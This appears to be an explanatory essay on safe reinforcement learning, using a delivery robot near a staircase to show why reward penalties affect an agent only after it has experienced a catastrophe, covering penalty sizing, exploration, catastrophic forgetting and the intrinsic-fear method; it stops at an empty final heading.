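# Why penalties teach an AI to avoid only the catastrophes it has met in training

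## Reward, penalties and what counts as a catastrophe

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers have used the method to train robots, game-playing programs and chatbots. To keep an agent from doing serious damage, they often subtract a large number from its reward whenever damage occurs. But because the agent learns by trial and error, one that starts without other knowledge has to cause the damage, or something like it, before the penalty can change what it does. That is acceptable for minor damage such as scuffed walls, but not for outcomes that must never happen even once.

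### A robot near a staircase

For example, a delivery robot might carry parcels along the upper floor of an office building, where a staircase opens off one of the corridors. The robot's *state* at each moment consists of its position, speed and heading, and whether it holds a parcel. It chooses an *action*, such as driving forward, turning or braking, which leads to a new state and a reward. The reward is 1 for each parcel it delivers and 0 at every other step. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The policy starts out more or less random, and training changes it without anyone writing the rule by hand.

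Most steps bring no reward, so the robot cannot judge an action by its immediate reward. It needs a *value estimate*, a prediction of the total future reward that follows from the action. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight in this total by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, where γ is a *discount factor* slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a parcel that will arrive in 60 steps by the back corridor is worth about 0.55 now. If the robot cuts across the landing at the top of the stairs and needs only 40 steps, the same parcel is worth about 0.67. Once the robot has estimates for both routes, it will take the landing.

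It gets those estimates by *exploration*, choosing actions other than the one that currently looks best. A robot that never explored would settle on the first route that worked. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that common exploration methods either pick actions at random or treat untried actions as promising, without any attempt to avoid danger. A robot that explores this way treats the top step like any other patch of floor it has not yet visited.

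### The penalty

An engineer who foresees the fall can subtract, say, 50 from the reward whenever the robot lands at the bottom of the stairs. The engineer only has to recognise a fall, not know how to prevent one. The learning algorithm doesn't have to change either, because it still maximises a single number. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) show in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if reward and harm share a discount factor, the value of "reward plus a weight times harm" equals the value of the reward plus the same weight times the value of the harm. A negative weight makes the harm term a penalty, and any ordinary algorithm can maximise the sum.

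How large must the penalty be? Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked this out for a world without chance. Suppose that once the robot can no longer stop in time, the fall follows within H steps. At best it collects the maximum reward, r_max, at each of those steps. A robot that stays safe collects at worst the minimum, r_min, for ever. The penalty has to tip the balance between these two cases. In their set-up the agent receives −C at every step after the catastrophe, without end, and the condition is

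C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, then C must exceed roughly 0.106, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6 at the moment of the fall. The engineer's penalty of 50 is well above this threshold. With any penalty above the threshold, the best possible policy never chooses an action that leads to a fall.

The guarantee holds only for the best possible policy, which follows from perfect value estimates. Thomas and colleagues note that nobody can compute those estimates without knowing how the world responds to each action. A robot in its first hour of training does not have this information. The penalty of 50 is in the engineer's code, but it affects the robot's estimates only when the robot falls.

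### Safe at the end, safe on average, safe throughout

Researchers use "safe reinforcement learning" for several demands, and a method that meets one can fail another badly.

The weakest safety requirement is that the *final* policy be safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that many algorithms for learning under constraints guarantee only this, and may break the constraints before learning has converged. A theorem in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that the policy the algorithm returns has zero violation. Each policy it runs during an early estimation phase may still exceed the limit by up to a bound d, and the theorem guarantees only that the total violation over the whole run stays below d times the length of that phase.

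This is often enough. If the agent learns in a good simulator and is deployed only afterwards, it risks no real failures while it learns. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) concludes that such training doesn't need safe exploration. A thousand simulated robots can fall down a simulated staircase without damaging a real one. But if the robot learns in a real building, or continues learning there after training in the simulator, its failures while learning can do real damage.

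A second demand is that violations be few *on average*. One of the most popular formulations in the survey by Wachi and colleagues assigns a cost to each harmful event and requires that the expected total cost of a run not exceed a threshold. If a fall has a cost of 1 and the threshold is 0.01, a policy that falls once in a hundred runs passes. A fleet that uses this policy for a thousand runs a day will have ten falls a day on average. This is a sensible way to limit minor damage, such as dented bumpers.

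A guarantee of safety throughout training can also rest on an average. Vignola and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that their algorithm is safe in every training episode with high probability. In their appendix, they define "safe" as keeping expected cost under a limit, which does not guarantee that each run stays under it. The constraint therefore applies throughout training, but that alone does not determine how many individual falls it permits.

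The strictest demand is that no policy used during training ever cause a catastrophe. For Yang and colleagues, this demand distinguishes safe exploration from safe reinforcement learning in general, because every intermediate policy must be safe as well as the final one. They require the constraint to hold at every step indefinitely, and they don't allow a run to be halted just before something goes wrong. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) similarly allows an agent to perform poorly while it learns but requires it to keep to the safety constraint in all episodes, though the limit is again on expected cost. The strictest formulations that Wachi and colleagues list require the constraint to hold at each step with probability 1. Researchers use these formulations for purposes such as planetary exploration and medical treatment.

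Proofs about learning algorithms usually give guarantees that hold with high probability, not with certainty. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, proves that with probability at least 1 − Tδ, all the policies its algorithm runs, including exploratory ones, stay within their constraints. Here T is the number of iterations and δ is a small chance of failure in each. Whether the remaining chance of failure is acceptable depends on what happens when a policy violates its constraints.

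A penalty can produce a safe final policy if learning goes well, and it can lower the average rate of catastrophes. It cannot by itself prevent every catastrophe, because it takes effect only after one has happened.

### Poor actions, catastrophes and points of no return

The strict demand makes sense only for a narrow class of events. If it covered every mistake, the robot could not learn, because it finds out that a route is slow by taking it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) therefore separate sub-optimal actions from catastrophic ones, which they define as actions that a human overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A car that is still learning may drive slowly but must not hit a pedestrian. For the delivery robot, a detour or a bump against a waste bin is a poor result, while a fall onto somebody climbing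 the stairs is a catastrophe. Because the definition relies on the overseer's judgement, the designers don't have to list every possible disaster, but the overseer must be able to recognise one.

A catastrophe can also become unavoidable before it happens. Thomas and colleagues let the engineer specify a set of unsafe states, then define a state outside that set as *irrecoverable* if every possible sequence of actions from it leads to an unsafe state. Their example is a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but would do so even if it braked immediately. The robot is in an irrecoverable state when it is rolling toward the stairs at full speed, half a metre from the edge, and needs a metre to stop.

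The engineer can specify the catastrophe but generally can't specify the irrecoverable states, because that would require knowing the braking distance, the floor and the weight of the parcel. The penalty therefore comes at the bottom of the stairs, although the error happened earlier, in the corridor. Thomas and colleagues assume that the gap between the two is short, but it can be longer. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if a correction at the last moment can still avert it. They contrast this with losing a point in the video game Pong, where the decisive error often happened hundreds of frames earlier.

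An irreversible change is not necessarily irrecoverable. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) compares cream stirred into coffee with a broken glass whose owner has only glue to mend it. Neither change can be undone, but only the broken glass is a loss. A courier robot that refused every irreversible step could never hand over a parcel.

Still, reversibility matters a great deal to the theory of exploration. Standard algorithms come with strong guarantees that they will explore well. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) traces these guarantees to an assumption called ergodicity, which means that some policy eventually leads from any state to any other, so every mistake can be undone. But most physical systems, according to the paper, would break before they had explored to any reasonable extent. For example, no policy can get the robot back upstairs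 once it has broken apart on the lower floor.

### The claim of 2017

In *model-free* learning, the agent learns from experience which actions lead to more reward, without learning to predict what those actions cause. The robot has learned a value for "drive forward at the landing" but can't predict what would happen if it did. In *model-based* learning, the agent also learns a *world model*, which predicts what happens after each action, and can use it to evaluate actions without taking them.

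Saunders and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning alone cannot make an agent safe from the start, because a model-free agent without prior knowledge will avoid a catastrophic action only if it has already tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the bad result. To solve this, they proposed having a human block such actions. The claim needs no experiment to support it, because it is an argument about where the agent's information comes from. If nothing in the robot's experience resembles a fall, its value estimates cannot reflect the penalty for one.

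In the claim, "or a similar one" allows for generalisation, since a robot that has fallen down one staircase may avoid the next if the two look alike to it. "Without prior knowledge" means the claim does not cover agents that start with demonstrations, simulators or cautious policies. The claim is limited to "model-free" agents because Saunders and colleagues thought that an agent with a good world model might learn about danger while staying safe, as chemists know to avoid certain substances that no human has ever been exposed to.

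Later work suggests that prior knowledge is the most important of these conditions. Thomas and colleagues agree that model-free algorithms typically have to commit some violations before they learn to avoid them. Their own model-based algorithm caused fewer violations in their simulated tasks, but it too begins by gathering data with a random policy. Yang and colleagues call safe exploration almost impossible in a completely unknown environment, whatever the method, because the agent could learn which transitions are dangerous only by making them. Vignola and colleagues write that without prior knowledge safety is "generally ill-posed", since nobody can certify any policy as safe.

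A world model helps only if there is reason to trust its predictions about places the agent has not visited. Yang and colleagues prove that this requires some assumption of continuity, roughly that similar actions in similar states have similar results. The staircase fits that assumption poorly, because moving across the landing is safe right up to the edge, but one centimetre further the agent falls.

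The claim is an example of what Amodei and colleagues had called *safe exploration* a year earlier, when they listed five practical problems in preventing AI accidents. Their example was a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. They class safe exploration with the problems in which the designers wrote down the right objective and the harm comes from too little or badly chosen training data. Penalties also have a different, better-known weakness, which they illustrate with a robot that knocks over a vase. A designer can penalise breaking the vase but may not be able to list everything else the robot could break. A complete list would fix that weakness, but it would not help the robot at the top of the stairs, whose designers did list the fall and set the right penalty.

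Amodei and colleagues also note that practitioners usually program the avoidance of catastrophes by hand. For example, a learning helicopter can have a fixed routine that overrides its policy and makes it climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works while only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. But even very little knowledge can be enough to tell which action is safer. They give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. That person hardly needs to know anything about the animal to see that the book is safer.

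Today's language-model agents, which write software and operate computers on a user's behalf, begin reinforcement learning with prior knowledge from text. Developers first train a neural network to predict text and then improve it by reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, including the task and the output of any tools. An action is the next piece of text, which may be a command that a computer then executes, and the policy is the network itself. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a second model trained on people's judgements of which answers are better. Using such a model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Wachi and colleagues count its use against harmful output among the crucial applications of safe reinforcement learning. A penalty enters the reward as it does for the robot, here as a low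 score for an answer that leaks a password or a command that deletes a customer's database. Much of the agents' practice takes place on isolated computers, where somebody can restore the database. The open question is how far their knowledge from text and practice carries over to a real database with no backup.

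## How a penalty changes behaviour, and why it needs an example

The learning algorithm determines how the delivery robot's penalty of 50 affects its policy. Two common kinds of algorithm are simple enough to work through with numbers.

### One update before the first fall and one after it

Q-learning, one of the simplest model-free algorithms, keeps a table with a value estimate Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. When the robot takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and arrives in a new state s′, the algorithm changes one entry of the table:

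Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions a′ that the robot could take next. Multiplying it by the discount factor γ and adding the reward gives a new estimate of the action's value. The learning rate α sets how far the old entry moves towards this new estimate. As before, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.99.

Suppose the robot is at the top step, where it can turn along the landing or drive forward. It has turned here many times, and its estimate for turning is 0.60. It has never driven forward, so that entry still has its starting value of 0. The robot turns once more, receives no reward and arrives at a spot where the best estimate is 0.68. The new entry for turning is

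0.60 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.99 × 0.68 − 0.60) ≈ 0.607.

The number 50 isn't used in this calculation, so the result would still be 0.607 if the engineer had written 5 or 5 million instead. The entry for driving forward stays at 0, because the algorithm changes an entry only when the robot takes that action in that state. The robot now prefers turning, but only because turning has led to reward. It rates driving off the edge the same as any other action it hasn't tried.

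Sooner or later it explores and drives forward. It falls, receives −50, and the run ends, so there is no next state to add. The entry for driving forward becomes

0 + 0.1 × (−50 − 0) = −5.

That one fall is enough to make driving forward look clearly worse than turning.

The effect spreads to earlier decisions more slowly. Suppose the robot speeds up in the corridor and gets into an irrecoverable state, where it can brake or swerve but will fall either way. After a first fall, in which it braked, the entry for braking is −5. The entry for swerving is still 0, and the update uses the highest of the next estimates, so speeding up still looks harmless. A second fall, after a swerve, brings both entries to −5. When the robot speeds up a third time, the entry for speeding up drops to about −0.5, but by then the robot is heading for its third fall. Some variants of the algorithm pass rewards back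 over several steps at once and need fewer repetitions, but they still need the first fall.

Q-learning's estimates provably become correct eventually. The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which for this robot includes driving off the top step.

### The same penalty in a policy gradient

Many algorithms, including most of those that developers use on language models, adjust the policy directly. They estimate a *policy gradient*, which gives the direction in which to change the policy's parameters so that the expected return (the total discounted reward of a run) rises fastest. In its basic form the gradient is an average over runs:

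gradient = average of [return of the run × ∇ log(probability of the actions taken)].

The symbol ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to the parameters. Training makes the actions in a run more likely if the return was high, and much less likely if it was very negative.

Suppose a policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of driving forward at the top step, and the probability of driving forward is 0.01. A run in which the robot turns has a return of 0.67 and contributes 0.67 × (−0.01) to the gradient estimate. A run in which it falls has a return of −50 and contributes −50 × 0.99. Weighting these contributions by how often each kind of run occurs gives the true gradient, about −0.50. Nearly all of it comes from the penalty, and it pushes the policy strongly away from driving forward.

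But the robot can only estimate this gradient, by averaging over a batch of, say, 20 runs. There is an 82% chance that the batch contains no fall, in which case the estimate is −0.0067. If the batch contains exactly one fall, the estimate is about −2.5. The average of the estimates over very many batches approaches the true gradient, but the penalty has no effect on the estimate from a batch without a fall. Raising the penalty from 50 to 5,000 would make the true gradient about a hundred times steeper and leave the estimate from such a batch at −0.0067.

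The reward for turning produces that small negative number, which makes driving forward slightly less likely. An agent can therefore drift away from a danger it has never met because it gets more reward elsewhere. This is luck, and it can't be relied on when the most rewarding route runs along the edge.

### How large the penalty must be

Once the agent has sampled the penalty, its size does matter. The threshold that Thomas and colleagues proved follows from comparing two discounted totals. An agent that makes an error H steps before the catastrophe collects at most

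[r_max (1 − γ^H) − C γ^H] / (1 − γ).

An agent that stays safe collects a total discounted reward of at least r_min / (1 − γ). Making the error is worse than staying safe if the agent's total after the error is smaller than this, and solving this inequality for C gives the earlier formula.

In the earlier example, ten steps at the maximum reward are worth about 9.6, which is the most the robot could gain from its error. The single penalty of 10.6, ten steps away, is worth about −9.6 now, just enough to cancel that gain.

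The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay. If the fall can come 100 steps after the error, the single penalty must exceed about 173, and for 500 steps it must exceed about 15,000. The engineer's penalty of 50 is sure to be enough only for delays of up to 40 steps. A more short-sighted agent, with γ = 0.9, needs a penalty above about 376,000 for a delay of 100 steps.

In *Safe Value Functions* (2021), Massiani, Heim and colleagues prove a similar result for systems without chance in which failure follows within a fixed time once it has become unavoidable. For these systems, there is always a finite penalty above which every optimal policy is safe and earns as much as any safe policy could. In one example, a robot perversely earns −1 per unit of time on a shelf and +1 while falling off it. With the settings they plot, the penalty for hitting the ground must exceed about 4.4 if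 the fall takes one unit of time and, by their formula, about 295 if it takes five. They conclude that where one bad state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one.

The size of the penalty needed also depends on the reward for the task. In another of their examples, a satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If it earns a reward only for settling at the target orbit, any penalty above zero is enough. If it earns a reward of 1 for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty has to be 111, because the satellite can then collect rewards even after failure has become unavoidable.

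A penalty is a poor tool for permitting a small amount of risk. Massiani and colleagues construct a case in which the best policy within the permitted risk takes a dangerous action 10% of the time. The agent does best by always taking the action if the penalty is below 10, and by never taking it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every frequency is equally good, so the agent has no reason to choose 10% over any other.

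Some algorithms reward a policy for staying random, which helps it explore. Such a policy always has some chance of choosing a dangerous action, but *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) shows that a large enough penalty can push the risk below any chosen level above zero.

These results, too, hold only for the best policy, and Massiani and colleagues write that learning safely is not their focus. They also do not know whether a finite penalty is still enough when a neural network stores the values, because changing the estimate for an unsafe state can change the estimates for safe ones. In practice, a very large penalty can make training unstable or discourage exploration.

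### How many runs it takes to meet a catastrophe

The robot can easily find the top step by accident, but many catastrophes are much rarer. If a catastrophe occurs in a fraction p of independent runs, the probability that n runs contain no such catastrophe is (1 − p)^n.

Suppose a policy causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 episodes on average. A training run of 1,000 episodes then has about a 90% chance of containing no catastrophe, and a run of 10,000 still has a 37% chance. The engineer needs about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At this rate, a penalty of 50 lowers the expected return by only 0.005 per episode. Raising the penalty to 50,000 lowers it by 5 and changes which policy is best, but about nine in ten training runs of 1,000 episodes would go exactly as before, because they contain no catastrophe to penalise.

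Even after n runs without a catastrophe, an engineer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it comes from setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of n clean runs, equal to 0.05. After 1,000 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 333. At that rate, a fleet making 1,000 deliveries a day would average three falls a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the engineer would need about three million clean runs, all with the same policy and in the same conditions. Earlier runs count for less if the policy is still learning, because it keeps changing.

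Penalties work better when repeated harm is tolerable. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model-free agent can find every unsafe action after a finite expected number of trials. In the simplest case, the agent plays a row of slot machines, some of which occasionally damage the player. It keeps trying machines and permanently drops any that do damage. It never drops a safe machine, and each unsafe one does damage exactly once. A machine that does damage once in 10,000 pulls stays in use for 10,000 pulls on average.

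Castellano and colleagues use a penalty of minus infinity for agents that move through a series of states. Their algorithm keeps a second table, separate from the rewards, in which every action starts at 0, meaning "presumed safe". An action's entry changes to minus infinity when the action causes damage, or when it leads to a state where every available action already has that value. The agent never chooses such an action again. So even an infinite penalty changes no entry until damage has occurred somewhere. Castellano and colleagues write that unsafe events during training are unavoidable because their method is model-free.

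They prove that the expected number of samples before the table is complete is at most

(L + 1) × (|S||A| / ρ) × log(|S||A| + 1),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ρ is a lower bound on the probability of any transition that can happen at all, and L is the longest delay between an unsafe action and visible damage. For 1,000 states, four actions, ρ = 0.1 and L = 10, the bound is about 3.6 million samples. Castellano and colleagues call it loose, and the true number may be much smaller. But the proof also lets the algorithm try any action in any state on demand, whereas a robot in a building has to drive to each state first.

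In their simulation, a robot had to cross a square room without hitting the walls or an obstacle. A robot that started with the finished safety table reached its goal in all 100 test runs. Ordinary Q-learning with a penalty of 100 for collisions reached it in only 49 of 100 after 50,000 episodes. This is good evidence that knowing what is unsafe makes the rest of the task easier to learn. But the table came from two million earlier episodes of random driving, each of which ended in a collision or after 100 steps. Those collisions are acceptable for a simulated robot, but even a finite number of damaging events is too many if the first one is a catastrophe.

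### Avoiding a catastrophe without causing it

Saunders and colleagues claim that a model-free agent must try a catastrophic action, or a similar one, before it can learn to avoid it. One apparent exception is an agent that starts with pessimistic estimates. If every entry in the robot's table starts at −50 instead of 0, an action that has done no harm soon has a higher estimate than an untried one. When the robot turns at the top step and nothing happens, the entry for turning rises from −50 to −49.95. From then on the robot prefers turning to driving forward, so it avoids the fall without ever having fallen.

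On its first visit to the top step, however, both entries were −50, so the robot had to pick an action at random. Pessimism makes the robot prefer actions it has already survived, but doesn't help it choose its first action in a new state. It also discourages useful experiments as much as dangerous ones, so the robot may never find the quicker route. For the robot to be safe and still make progress, someone who knows the building has to mark some actions as acceptable in advance.

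Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, studied how much such an agent still has to learn. They assume that it already has a policy for its task and changes an action only when the action seems unsafe. It then needs to rule out only the unsafe actions that it would otherwise rank above the best safe one, which they call the critical set. A robot that would never drive backwards down the stairs anyway doesn't need to learn that this is dangerous. In a small simulation of a hovering craft, they started the agent with a cautious estimate of which actions were safe. After 20 episodes, its policy was safe from nearly every state in which safety was possible, but it had failed four times. The cautious start and the smaller set of actions to rule out probably kept the number of failures low, but the agent still needed examples of failure.

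Generalisation also lets an agent learn from fewer failures. A table treats every state separately, but a neural network or other statistical model applies what it learns in one state to others. Suppose the robot's value estimate depends partly on whether its sensors detect a drop ahead. One fall then lowers the estimate wherever they detect a drop. *A Learnable Safety Measure*, by Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019), uses one such model, a Gaussian process, to estimate how safe each action is. They report that failures fell greatly during learning, although they could guarantee safety only afterwards.

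A mild accident may sometimes teach an agent to avoid a severe one, but only if the two situations look alike to the agent in the respect that matters. A robot that has learned to avoid visible drops will still drive onto a glass panel that can't bear its weight, and it may refuse a harmless ramp. The designer can't fix these errors by changing the penalty, because the penalty doesn't determine which situations look alike to the robot.

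A robot with a world model can learn from the penalty without falling. Suppose the robot has learned to predict its own motion from rolling down gentle ramps and off low kerbs. An engineer has given it a description of unsafe states that includes lying at the bottom of the stairs. The robot can then simulate driving forward, predict where it will end up, check that state against the description and apply the penalty to the simulated step. The update is the same as after a real fall, so the entry for driving forward becomes −5 while the robot is still on the landing.

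The robot needs both the model and the description. The model lets it predict which actions would land it at the bottom of the stairs, and the description gives it a reason to avoid landing there.

Thomas and colleagues, whose algorithm works broadly in this way, prove a guarantee for a cautious version of the idea. For each action, the model predicts a set of possible outcomes that always includes the real one, and the agent values the action by the worst outcome in the set. If at least one action's value is no lower than that of the worst possible future in which an agent stays safe, the agent will choose a safe action. But far from any state the agent has visited, the model may have to include so many possible outcomes that no action meets this condition.

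For language models, the most important exception is knowledge from text. A chemist can avoid an untested substance without an example of it poisoning anyone, by reasoning from its structure and from what others have written about the effects of related substances. Similarly, a language model trained on engineers' accounts of deleted databases may rarely issue the command that deletes one, even before it has received any penalty.

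A model that rarely issues the command is safer from the start, but it also gives developers fewer examples to penalise. If it would issue the command once in a million tasks, developers would need about three million tasks for a 95% chance of penalising it at least once. Meanwhile, the reward for finishing tasks keeps changing the same network. If those changes make the command more likely, the penalty can't counteract them until the model has issued the command. Saunders and colleagues warn of a similar problem with policies copied from human demonstrations, where later reinforcement learning can introduce catastrophic behaviour that the demonstrations did not contain.

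None of these exceptions contradicts the 2017 claim, but they show what it depends on. An agent can avoid a catastrophe without ever having caused one, as long as it has some evidence about which actions lead there. That evidence can come from its own accidents, a model, an engineer or other people's writing. The penalty only sets how bad the outcome is and gives no information about what causes it.

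## Why one catastrophe is not enough

If the delivery robot keeps its value estimates in a table, then after it falls down the stairs, the entry for driving forward at the top step stays at −5 until the robot tries it again. But a real building has far too many states for a table, so most modern agents compute their estimates with a neural network. All the estimates then depend on the same numbers, the network's weights, and every update changes some of them. Updates made while the robot drives safely somewhere else can therefore erase what it learned from the fall. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, where "catastrophic" describes how much knowledge is lost, whether or not that knowledge concerns a catastrophe.

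### How safe driving can erase a fall

A network with only two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose the robot estimates the value of driving forward as

b + w × d,

where d is a sensor reading that rises from 0 in the corridor to 1 at the top step. After several falls, b is 0.60 and w is −10. The estimate is 0.60 in the corridor and −9.4 at the top step, so the robot keeps away from the edge.

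On the landing, where d is 0.2, the estimate is −1.4, which is too low because the robot can cross the landing safely and doing so is worth 0.67. The robot sometimes crosses it while exploring, and each crossing raises the estimate. Its trips along the corridor keep the estimate there at 0.60. After enough updates, the weights settle at b = 0.60 and w = 0.35, the only values that fit both places. The estimate for driving forward at the top step is now 0.95, higher than the estimate for crossing the landing, even though the robot has had no new experience at the top step.

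A larger network could fit all three places at once. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that practised four tasks in random order reached about the same success rates as agents that practised only one, so their networks had room for all four. The robot's problem is its data. Once it avoids the stairs, its new runs contain no falls, so training on them does nothing to keep the network's estimate at the top step low.

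Many algorithms slow the forgetting with a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that they sample at random for each update. A full buffer discards its oldest steps, eventually including the last fall. Even a buffer that kept every step would rarely supply a fall. If it held one fall among a million steps and each update used 32 steps, the fall would appear in about one update in 31,000. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports that forgetting in Q-learning became milder and steadier as the buffer grew, but that agents performed their task best with a buffer of intermediate size. Many policy gradient algorithms have no buffer and learn only from their latest runs.

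### Two toy problems

In *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning*, Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016) showed this happening in very simple games. They named it after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must roll the same boulder uphill for ever. Their agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which use a neural network in place of Q-learning's table.

In the game *Adventure Seeker*, a player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn, the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and receives a reward equal to the position. A player who goes beyond 1 falls off, and the episode ends. The best policy is therefore to go right below some threshold and left above it. The DQN quickly learned a nearly optimal threshold, but as training continued, it switched back and forth between that policy and one that always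 goes right. The rate of falls settled at a constant level and did not decline with further training.

Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent can fail in four ways, by letting the pole fall to either side or by running the cart off either end. A DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times, and its failure rate also levelled off above zero.

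They tested whether the cause was a known instability in Q-learning, which updates its estimates as if the agent will always take the best next action, even when it doesn't. A variant that learns from the agent's actual policy did no better. They also tried drawing failures from the buffer more often, which didn't help. This second result doesn't fit their explanation well, because the extra failures should have made up for the missing data. Perhaps the extra samples mostly came from the last moments before a failure, when the agent could no longer prevent it.

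### A large penalty in Pong

In both toy problems, a catastrophe merely ended the episode and its rewards. A large explicit penalty might work better, so Saunders and colleagues tested penalties in three Atari games. In Pong, they defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen. A person blocked every attempt during the first phase of training. After that, one group of agents received only a penalty for each catastrophe. The penalty was 46 points more than the highest total reward an agent could earn in an episode. In Road Runner the margin was 15,000, so no reward could make a catastrophe worthwhile in either game. In Space Invaders the penalty could not be that large, because the learning algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1.

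Agents with neither blocking nor penalties caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The penalty greatly reduced that number, but the penalised agents' catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games.

To find out why, Saunders and colleagues studied a Pong agent that still had a Blocker, which stops a catastrophic action before it takes effect. This let them count attempts without letting any succeed. The agent received the penalty for each attempt. An agent that samples its actions from the policy's probabilities will occasionally pick a very unlikely one, so they also tested a version that always took the most probable action. They ran both versions with learning switched on and off. The table gives attempted catastrophes per episode, with standard errors in brackets.

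| How the agent picked actions | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness while learning continued raised the rate from about one attempt in 83 episodes to one in 13, whereas it would have lowered the rate if bad luck had been the main cause. A likely reason for the increase is that whenever an update made the catastrophic action the most probable one, the agent without randomness took it every time until the penalty corrected the policy. Switching learning off lowered the rate both with and without randomness, which is strong evidence for forgetting. Saunders and colleagues also found that after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3.

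The penalty pushed the probability of the catastrophic action down after each attempt, but it then drifted up again. A Blocker kept these attempts from doing damage, but an agent with only a penalty needs a real catastrophe each time to push the probability back down. Switching learning off is not a general solution, because it preserves whatever policy the agent has at that moment, including one that gives the catastrophic action a probability of 0.3, and prevents the agent from adapting to anything new.

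### A separate model of danger

Lipton and colleagues proposed *intrinsic fear*, a way to remind the agent without another catastrophe. Alongside the DQN, they train a second network, the fear model, to estimate the probability F(s) that state s will lead to a catastrophe within a certain number of steps, called the *fear radius*. The method needs only a detector that recognises a catastrophe when it happens, such as an impact sensor on a car, so nobody has to specify in advance which states are dangerous.

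After each catastrophe, the algorithm adds the episode's states within the fear radius to a buffer of danger states and the earlier ones to a buffer of safe states. The fear model trains on samples drawn equally from the two buffers, so danger states make up half of every sample, however rare catastrophes have become.

The fear model then changes what the DQN learns. When an action brings reward r and leads to state s′, the DQN moves its value estimate towards

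r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′).

The first two terms are the usual Q-learning target, written without the discount factor. The *fear factor* λ sets the strength of the new term. If the delivery robot had a fear factor of 50 and the fear model estimated a 0.3 chance of a fall at some spot near the stairs, moving there would lower the target by 15. The robot would receive this penalty whenever it came near the stairs, even if it never fell again.

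Penalising danger could also make the agent avoid useful states. In a 2018 revision, Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the agent would lose this way. If the fear model is zero outside the danger zone, and the best policy for the original task spends at most a fraction ε of its steps inside it, the penalty lowers that policy's average reward by at most λε per step. The best policy under the penalty must do at least as well after its own penalty is subtracted, and its reward before subtraction is at least as high. Its average reward on the original task is therefore at most λε per step below the best possible.

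With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the bound is only 0.005. With λ = 40, the value used in *Adventure Seeker*, it is 0.4 per turn. The guarantee is then weak, because the reward per turn in that game never exceeds 1. Errors in the fear model loosen the bound further by adding terms to it, one of which depends on how much the agent's visits to different states shift when the fear model changes.

In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5, every agent stopped falling within 14 runs and never fell again. Cart-Pole was harder. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps after only a few hundred failures, but others did badly. For those agents, the fear model detected danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore lengthened the radius to 20. But early episodes were shorter than 20 steps, so every state in them counted as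 dangerous and training broke down. They solved this by raising the fear factor gradually over the first million steps.

The Atari results are less encouraging for safety. In Seaquest, where a diver shoots fish and must surface for air, every lost life counted as a catastrophe. With a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5, agents with intrinsic fear scored significantly higher than plain DQNs over three runs but lost lives at a similar rate. They seem to have lost fewer lives at first and later accepted more deaths in exchange for points. A larger fear factor might have prevented that trade. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the plain DQN scored zero and the agent with intrinsic fear learned to play, so fear can evidently help an agent learn a task even where it doesn't make the agent safer.

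The fear model doesn't help with the first catastrophe, because its danger buffer starts empty. Even the successful Cart-Pole agents failed hundreds of times. If a new kind of catastrophe doesn't resemble the old ones, the model may give it a low probability until it happens. Lipton and colleagues add that the method may fail where a single action can cause a catastrophe from any state. A command that deletes a database is nearly such a case, since the steps before it may look ordinary.

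### Forgetting in more recent systems

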